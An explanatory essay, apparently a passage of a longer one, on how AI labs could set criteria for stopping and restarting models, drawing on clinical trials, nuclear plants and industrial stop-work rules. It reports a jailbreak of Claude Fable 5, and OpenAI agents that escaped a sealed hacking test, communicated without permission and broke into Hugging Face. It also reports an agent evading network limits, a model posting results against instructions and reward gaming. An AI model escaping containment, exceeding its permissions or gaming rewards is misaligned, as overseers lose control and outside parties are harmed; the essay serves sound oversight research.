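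Nobody can observe *p*, so the lab has to translate these percentages into test results. Suppose that one in 100 reported jailbreaks is serious, and that the biologist finds three or more useful answers for 80 percent of serious jailbreaks and 5 percent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, finding three or more raises *p* from 1 percent to about 14 percent, and finding two or fewer lowers it to about 0.2 percent. These numbers give the criterion described above. Before the grading, *p* is 1 percent, which justifies the restriction but not withdrawal. Three or more useful answers justify withdrawal, and with fewer the lab should lift the restriction.

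### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Neither Anthropic nor the US government had agreed on a rule like this when they fell out over Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers blocked both dangerous requests and a wide range of probably harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a safety margin, meant to ensure that someone who gets past the classifiers will usually get help only with the probably harmless requests.

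On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, and that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without providing details.

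Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide. They had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government examined Amazon's report, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests it blocks. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

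### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic set out its case on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the government's evidence amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws were already known and fairly simple, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything.

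Later tests mostly supported this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

The officials' case is harder to reconstruct because they made it through unnamed sources. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness". This person said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official said other models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*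 (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

The officials had a reasonable argument. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models shows that Amazon's researchers hadn't extracted anything special, but a more determined attacker might extract more with a variation on the same trick, since Fable 5 was far more capable than Claude Haiku. In the formula's terms, Anthropic was arguing that *a* was close to zero for the behaviour in the report, while officials were worried about a larger *D* behind it.

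Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise described it as odd that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. It quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

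In late July the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while bypassing those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. This is encouraging for the version with the new classifier, but it can't show how strong the June version was.

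Anthropic seems to have been right about the finding, except that it described the bypass as involving only routine defensive work. The list of restricted uses it published after the model returned includes writing exploits, so the safeguards failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the result was harmless.

Suppose that before that failure, there was a 1 percent chance that Fable 5 had a serious undiscovered jailbreak. Researchers would find some minor jailbreak in perhaps 95 percent of models with a serious one and 80 percent of models without. Finding a minor one then raises the chance of a serious one only to about 1.2 percent. With the invented figures used earlier, that is too low to justify withdrawal but easily high enough to justify restricting one function for a few days. Anthropic could have routed vulnerability-finding requests to Opus 4.8 while everyone examined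 the report, which is roughly what the new classifier ended up doing for the requests it blocks. Nobody has reported whether either side proposed this restriction on the Friday, or whether the officials would have accepted it.

A criterion agreed before the launch could have made that the default. It might have required anyone reporting a bypass to share the exact prompts, which both sides would then run on Fable 5 and several widely available models. Anthropic would have had to restrict the affected function until they had compared the results. Anthropic had already made a first such comparison by Friday night. Under this criterion, the officials could have checked the answer themselves, and Anthropic would have known what it needed to prove.

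### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic drew a similar lesson when it restored Fable 5. It pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, so governments had no standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

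The draft that Anthropic published in early July rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth**: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

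The sum of the four scores gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because engineers have no quick fix or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

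Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0. The rating also depends on the date. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, just before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly. The same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner can find the flaw.

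Amazon's finding is a useful exercise, since the four axes separate the points on which the two sides could disagree.

| Axis | The case for a low score | The case for a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code | The technique might also reach flaws that only Fable 5 can find |
| Breadth | The demonstration covered a few simple flaws | Asking a model to fix bugs could work on any codebase |
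| Ease of weaponization | Someone would still have to turn a demonstration into an attack | The prompts needed little skill |
| Discoverability | Amazon hadn't published the technique | Amazon reported it two days after launch, and defenders ask similar questions every day |

On the published evidence, capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. The right-hand column contains a fairly good case on the last three axes, but those axes count only if the technique gives an attacker something new. The score is therefore real progress, because it turns a dispute about national security into a question engineers can test, which is whether these prompts get anything out of Fable 5 that they don't get out of other models.

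However, Anthropic wrote the scale just after the incident, and the rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring produces the answer Anthropic had been defending. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but it means the Amazon finding can't be used to test it. The scale also measures capability gain against a baseline that moves. If several labs release strong models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers already have, so every lab's score falls while the total danger rises.

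The scale is also only partly a precommitted criterion, since it defines the evidence and the levels but not all the responses. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't said which level would lead it to withdraw a model, or what it would do if people couldn't quickly agree on the score.

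Someone also has to report the jailbreak before anyone can score it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, but submitters are not paid. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a CVSS-style system that grades the severity of jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. The system was still a proposal as of November 10, 2026.

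### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have been writing rules of this kind for half a century. In a large drug trial, the doctors treating patients usually don't know who is getting the drug and who a placebo. A data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug reviews the results at set times and recommends whether to continue. It may find that the drug is harmful, or so clearly beneficial that it would be wrong to keep withholding it from the placebo group.

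Checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. That probability is called the p-value, and it is different from *p*, the probability that a flaw is serious. With one look at the data, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing. Each additional look gives it another chance to pass by luck. Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that the chance of a false alarm reaches about 14 percent by the fifth look.

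Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a remedy in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). Under their method, the board requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and less at each later one, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5 percent. These are the values for five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far if the board uses 5 percent every time | p-value needed to stop under O'Brien and Fleming's method |
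|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.041 |

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack, used boundaries like these with seven planned looks at the data. At the second look, the drug's advantage was 2.24 standard errors, past the conventional threshold of 1.96 but well short of the trial's boundary of about 3.9, and the board let the trial continue. At the sixth look, the advantage was 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped nine months early. Because the board waited, some patients on the placebo presumably died who would have lived on the drug, but doctors got a result they could trust.

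Labs face the same problem when they test a released model repeatedly. A daily check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm in about 26 percent of months, if each day's result is independent. Repeated testing can also wrongly favour keeping a model up. If a faulty model passes a safety test 20 percent of the time and engineers rerun the test until it passes, the model has a 49 percent chance of passing within three attempts. A dissenter on either side should therefore ask how many times engineers ran the test, and the criterion should fix that number in advance.

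A lab shouldn't copy the trials' stopping boundaries, though. Stopping a trial early usually ends the experiment for good, so it makes sense to require extreme evidence at the start. A lab can restrict a function tonight and restore it tomorrow, so it can act on weak evidence when the action is mild and easy to reverse, and require strong evidence for a long withdrawal. Trial boards often make a similar distinction by requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

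The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a good example of why harm needs its own boundary. Doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and the trial's designers were so confident in them that they planned to test only for benefit. The monitoring board added a boundary for harm before it looked at the results. Two of the drugs turned out to be killing patients. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Debra Echt and colleagues, 1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

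### A clock that runs towards shutdown

Trial boards meet every few months, so their rules offer little guidance on decisions that must be made within hours. Nuclear plants have rules for such decisions. An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. Each requirement is called a limiting condition for operation and has a time limit for repairs.

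The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors set deadlines for repairing the two emergency diesel generators that supply power if the grid fails. If one is out, operators have 72 hours to fix it. If both are out, they have two hours to get one working. If they miss the deadline, they have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to bring the reactor to a cold shutdown. In situations that aren't listed, a general rule requires operators to start preparing to shut down within one hour, stop the reaction within seven, and reach cold shutdown within 37.

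These rules have all four parts of a precommitted criterion, and the default is the most instructive part. The reactor will be shut down unless someone repairs the generator within a fixed period, so an engineer who thinks the plant is unsafe doesn't have to win an argument. Anyone who thinks the shutdown is unnecessary can use that period to make the repair.

The time limits also let a plant keep running with a fault for a while, since its other safeguards remain. A lab could do the same. If its biology classifier fails but monitoring still works, the lab might allow two hours for repairs before it switches off biology answers. If both fail, it would switch them off at once. The analogy is weaker for jailbreaks. A stopped generator is easy to notice, and engineers know from decades of records how often generators fail, whereas a lab may spend most of the two hours finding out whether its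 classifier is broken.

### Rules that change when they bind

The main objection to fixing criteria in advance is that a lab can rewrite its own criteria as soon as they become inconvenient. Anthropic's record partly supports this objection.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for protecting a model's weights against theft. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to guard against, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by one of a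 few employees. That may well be true, but Anthropic could have made the change at any time since 2023 and did so only just before the standard first applied.

Anthropic also revised two risk thresholds in 2026. In May it changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons. In July it changed its threshold for automated AI research, which it had already adjusted in April. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

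Anthropic openly lists both changes near the beginning of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed newsletter review, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new research threshold harder to understand but fine. He worries more about the new biological threshold, because a model could make biological weapons easier to develop without replacing an expert.

His larger complaint is that he no longer takes such documents literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would also expect a lab to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks labs should honour a threshold even when they believe a case "should not count", because commitments exist for exactly those cases and people in a hurry to release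 something will rationalise.

The same report describes an unreleased internal model, Model 2, that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Neither score means a model had crossed the earlier research threshold. But Anthropic revised that threshold while it had a stronger model in-house, and outsiders can't tell whether the people who revised it knew which wording would be more convenient.

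There is also a serious case for revising rules, because labs often get the first version wrong when they write it before seeing what it regulates. Anthropic's original policy required stricter protections if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't call for them. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests can miss new dangers as well as exaggerate old ones. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a lab that could never relax a rule would have a strong incentive to write only weak ones. He also thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have so far looked good.

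Clinical trials offer a good model for when a lab may revise a rule. The heart-rhythm trial's board also changed its stopping rule, but it did so before seeing the results, so nobody could suspect it of fitting the rule to the data. An AI lab can rarely do the same, since its staff use new models every day. It can get closer by delaying any loosening of its rules. If a looser threshold took effect only after, say, 60 days, the lab would have to apply the old one to whatever model it was about to release. A stricter threshold could apply at once. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides a second opinion, but changes can take effect the day the company publishes them.

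A lab could also apply both the old and new wordings of a threshold to the next case and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the change affected the outcome and, if so, what it allowed. With a 60-day delay, a lab will sometimes hold back a harmless model because of a badly written rule. Mowshowitz would accept this kind of drawback, and he is probably right for a rule about weapons, but 60 days is too long for a minor rule, such as one about a model's tone.

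### When the rule does not fit

A criterion can make dissent harder, because a lab with an official threshold can dismiss any concern by saying it hasn't crossed the threshold. The April 2025 GPT-4o update passed the safety tests that could block a launch, but expert testers objected to something those tests didn't measure. Anthropic investigates staff reports that the company has violated its policy and protects the people who make them, but an engineer who thinks the policy misses a danger has no violation to report.

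The lab should therefore let people challenge the criterion itself during an emergency, but require them to say which part is wrong. They might object to the evidence because the biologist graded answers from the wrong version of the model, or to the threshold because three useful answers are too many when one is a complete recipe. They might object to the action because withdrawal would cut off a hospital, or to the default because the only person who can do the grading is on a plane. The decider can check each of these objections fairly quickly.

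American nuclear regulation allows two kinds of exception to a plant's operating limits. Under section 50.54(x) of the federal rules, a plant may depart from its technical specifications in an emergency if public safety requires it immediately and no permitted action would obviously give adequate protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. If an automatic shutdown would be pointless or would itself add risk, the plant can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to enforce the limit for a short time. The people who want to keep running must then justify it to someone outside the plant.

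An AI lab could adopt a similar arrangement. The decider could choose alone to take stronger action than the criterion requires, if that action is easy to reverse. To take weaker action, they would need the agreement of a named person who isn't responsible for the product's revenue. In both cases, they would record which part of the rule failed and when the exception expires. The criterion would then apply again unless someone renewed the exception with new evidence.

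Suppose the biologist finds four useful answers, above the threshold of three, so the criterion requires withdrawal. An engineer objects that all four came from a single prompt that the patched classifier now blocks, and that a public health team needs the model tonight. The decider and the second approver let the model stay up until 9 a.m. with biology questions limited to vetted users, on condition that the engineer tries 40 new variants of the prompt before then. If any variant works, the lab withdraws the model without another meeting. If the same exception comes up three times in a year, the lab should change the rule, preferably in a week without an emergency.

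## Who may stop a model and who may restart it

A criterion for withdrawing a model is of little use overnight if the on-call engineer has to wake the decider before applying it. A lab can avoid this delay by giving the engineer stop authority, the right to halt an activity without first getting permission. After halting the activity, the engineer explains why and hands the matter to the decider.

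A veto is more powerful than the authority to stop a model, because its holder can block a plan for as long as they object, whereas the decider can reverse a stop once there is good reason to. Advice is less powerful, because an adviser such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to persuade someone to act. Stop authority also requires a working way to turn the model off. If only two people have the access needed to do that and both are asleep, nobody else can stop the model, whatever the written policy says.

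### Why restarting needs a stricter rule

One person's doubt can be enough to stop a model for an hour, since a short stop is easy to undo. The stop contains the danger while people investigate. Before a restart, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that they understand the fault, because a mistaken restart exposes everyone to it again.

A lab should let many people stop a model but very few restart it. Suppose ten engineers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a faulty model safe. If any of them could restart it alone, and they judged independently, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each act alone, the person keenest to act determines the outcome, and that person may be keen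 only because of a mistake. Letting many people stop a model makes needless stops more likely for the same reason, but a lab can tolerate some of those if they are short.

To show that they understand a fault, the people who want to restart a model should be able to reproduce it and show that their fix also blocks close variations of it. They don't have to explain why the neural network behaved as it did, which could take months. If they can't find the cause, they might still restart the model behind a second safeguard that would contain the fault if it came back.

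A strict restart rule can be unfair to people who think the stop was a mistake. The lab should keep an approver on call who has to answer their restart requests within a set time and give reasons. Otherwise, an alarm that one person raised in a minute could keep a harmless model offline for days.

### OpenAI's hacking tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to stop a test of several models' hacking ability when it should have, and later resumed testing before it understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, working as autonomous agents on long tasks, communicated without permission, got onto the internet from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

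All of this happened in a test rather than in a released product. The main model was an internal prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer, so the incident is weak evidence of how models behave for ordinary users. Stopping should also have been an easier decision than it would be for a product, because halting a test delays some research but doesn't cut off a service that a hospital might rely on. In the threshold formula, *W* was small, while *D* included harm to people outside the test.

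The dates below come from that post and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of the July 5 response did not learn what this meant |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and found the agents' messages | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
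| July 5 | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal server | They took the server offline and closed the known routes |
| July 7 | The server was running again with new protections | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

Two groups had therefore seen the agents' messages before July 5, but the leaders of that day's response did not know about the messages or why they mattered. They saw only a compromised server, which they quickly repaired. The agents still had some tasks that looked impossible and still tended to look for ways around restrictions. On July 8, the day after the tests resumed, the agents got back onto the internet by another route.

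A restart rule could have forced someone to ask why the agents had attacked the server and what they would try next. A message asking every research team whether they had seen anything similar would have taken a few hours and might have reached the people who saw the warning signs in May. The group had the facts but hadn't put them together, as in Stasser and Titus's student election.

The June decision is easier to defend. Staff running a hacking test expect alerts about apparent hacking, and most such alerts presumably mean the test is working. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue, or who else could have overruled them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among the signs OpenAI missed. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

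OpenAI was also slow to realise that the problem was its own. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. An outside investigation doesn't establish what went wrong in May and June, because OpenAI asked for a review of only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

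### Pause unless someone clears the alarm

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, the response for each level of severity and the teams that must take part. It will also specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI's published list of these decisions doesn't include the job titles of the people who will make them, so outsiders can't tell whether the person approving a restart will be independent of the team that wants it.

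OpenAI's most concrete change is a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Automated monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of them detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

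The new rule is a big improvement because it reverses the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because nobody was convinced it should stop, but now a test stops unless someone can clear the alarm, much as a nuclear plant shuts down unless someone repairs the generator. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That comparison favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the same incident.

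The rule's weak point is what counts as a false alert. The staff on call in June correctly identified where the alert came from, and if that had been enough to clear it, the 30-minute rule would have changed nothing. Responders should have to show both where the activity came from and that it is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with alerts about the environments in which the company trains models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these alerts as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing them.

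In another incident, on September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

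OpenAI considered this incident less severe than July's, and it is unclear whether the alert was serious enough to trigger the 30-minute rule. Either way, people knew about the problem within 20 minutes but took more than two hours to end one training run. A lab should regularly practise stopping real runs.

### Coming back from a pause

OpenAI had handled an earlier restart better. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that published its results on a public website after staff told it to post them only in the company's chat system. OpenAI paused access after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

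OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. It restored access to a limited group and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence is modest, since OpenAI graded its own results and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. But it is the right kind, because the replay tested the fix on the failures that caused the pause. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so the care it took with this restart clearly hadn't become standard practice across the company.

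The pause that OpenAI announced in August was much broader. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and prioritized safety work. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Starting small is sensible because a small run can expose a bad fix before much depends on it. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Outside experts estimated that the computing for investigating the July incident alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

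The length of a pause matters less than the conditions for ending it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* cites the argument of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that labs should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar instead of setting a fixed delay. The September escape suggests that OpenAI's bar in August was too low. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July incident proved insufficient.

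OpenAI paused training again, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24 that training had resumed. This time OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new training environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened machines and new paths to the internet among their findings. An approver learns far more from a serious attempt to break the fix than from an engineer's assurance that it is in place.

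Anthropic used a similar condition in a less urgent case. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

### Rolling back before diagnosing

Many software teams restore a service first and look for the cause later, which may seem to contradict a strict restart rule. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Betsy Beyer and other Google engineers, advises people to get the system working as well as they can during a major outage before searching for the root cause. Google found that about 70 percent of outages came from changes to a live system, so undoing the latest change is often a good guess even when nobody knows what is wrong with it.

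Engineers can roll back a model before they understand the fault, because a rollback runs the earlier version and leaves the faulty one switched off. They need to understand the fault only before they bring the newer version back. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o in April 2025. Labs can also roll back a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned this behavior. It also changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

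But an untested rollback can make a failure worse. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, engineers had installed new code correctly on seven servers but missed an eighth, where an obsolete function was causing the problem. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. A lab should therefore test in advance that its earlier version still works with its current classifiers, and stop the model if a rollback makes things worse.

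### Incident command and the line-stop cord

When several teams respond to an emergency, each may assume that another is in charge. Californian fire agencies developed incident command after struggling to coordinate during disastrous wildfires in 1970. One commander runs the response, others have defined jobs, and a departing commander explicitly hands over to the next. A safety officer can stop an unsafe action without asking the commander. Google's engineers use a version of incident command for outages.

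Incident command might have helped OpenAI in July by giving one person the job of collecting what the security and research teams knew. But the evidence for incident command is mostly descriptive. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre concluded in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) that it works best when responders already belong to the same community and the demands are routine for them. An AI incident may meet neither condition, so a lab should rehearse with the people who would respond.

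Toyota lets workers on its assembly lines stop production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the leader has solved the problem and cancelled the alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also gives responders a short period to clear an alert, but its staff still have to act, whereas Toyota's line stops automatically.

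In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), John Shook, who worked for Toyota, describes how the company brought this system to NUMMI, a Californian factory it ran with General Motors. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop it" whenever they found a problem. The distinction is useful for a lab because an engineer who is obliged to stop a suspicious run doesn't have to justify daring to stop it.

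NUMMI rehired many workers from one of GM's worst plants. Shook reports that within a year NUMMI's quality was the best in GM and absenteeism had fallen from at least 20 percent to about 2 percent. The cord can't account for all of the improvement, since Toyota also changed the training, the management and the way people did their jobs.

### A power that people rarely use

The oil and gas industry probably has the clearest rules on stopping and restarting work. Since 2013, federal regulations for American offshore platforms have required operators to let all personnel stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform determines that the danger is gone, and that person must record the decision in writing.

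Authority to stop work does little if people don't use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority before the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. The national commission that investigated the disaster found that, hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. Pressure kept building when it should have stayed at zero, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. A survey of rig workers by Lloyd's Register shortly before the explosion, which the *New York Times* later obtained, found that only about half felt they could report risky actions without reprisal.

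Workers also have reasons besides fear for not stopping work. *“We Can Stop Work, but Then Nothing Gets Done”* (2018), by David Weber and colleagues, examines the obstacles, including the one in its title. *Deciding to Stop Work or Deciding How Work Is Done?* (2021), by Jop Havinga, Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae, argues that workers seldom face a clear choice between stopping and carrying on, and more often adjust the work as they go. That suggests also giving a lab's engineers milder options, such as cutting a test's network access, which they may use sooner than a full stop.

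The best controlled evidence comes from hospitals. In the MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, 23 Australian hospitals either introduced an emergency team or carried on as before. Staff could call the team if a patient's vital signs crossed set limits or if they were simply worried. The hospitals with teams did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care. Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Calling for help is easier than stopping a model, so a lab can't assume that giving staff the power to stop one will change much by itself.

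Airlines have tried to solve this problem with training. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel but hadn't got the captain to act. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended teaching junior crew to be more assertive, and airlines developed the training now called crew resource management.

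Junior pilots learn to escalate in steps, often from a question to a warning, then to a direct challenge, and finally to taking over. At a lab, an engineer might first ask whether the agents can reach the internet, then warn the response leader that they probably can. If the leader still wants to resume, she says that the tests should stay off until someone has checked, and if that fails, she stops the tests herself. The steps are useful because the leader may not recognise a polite question as an objection.

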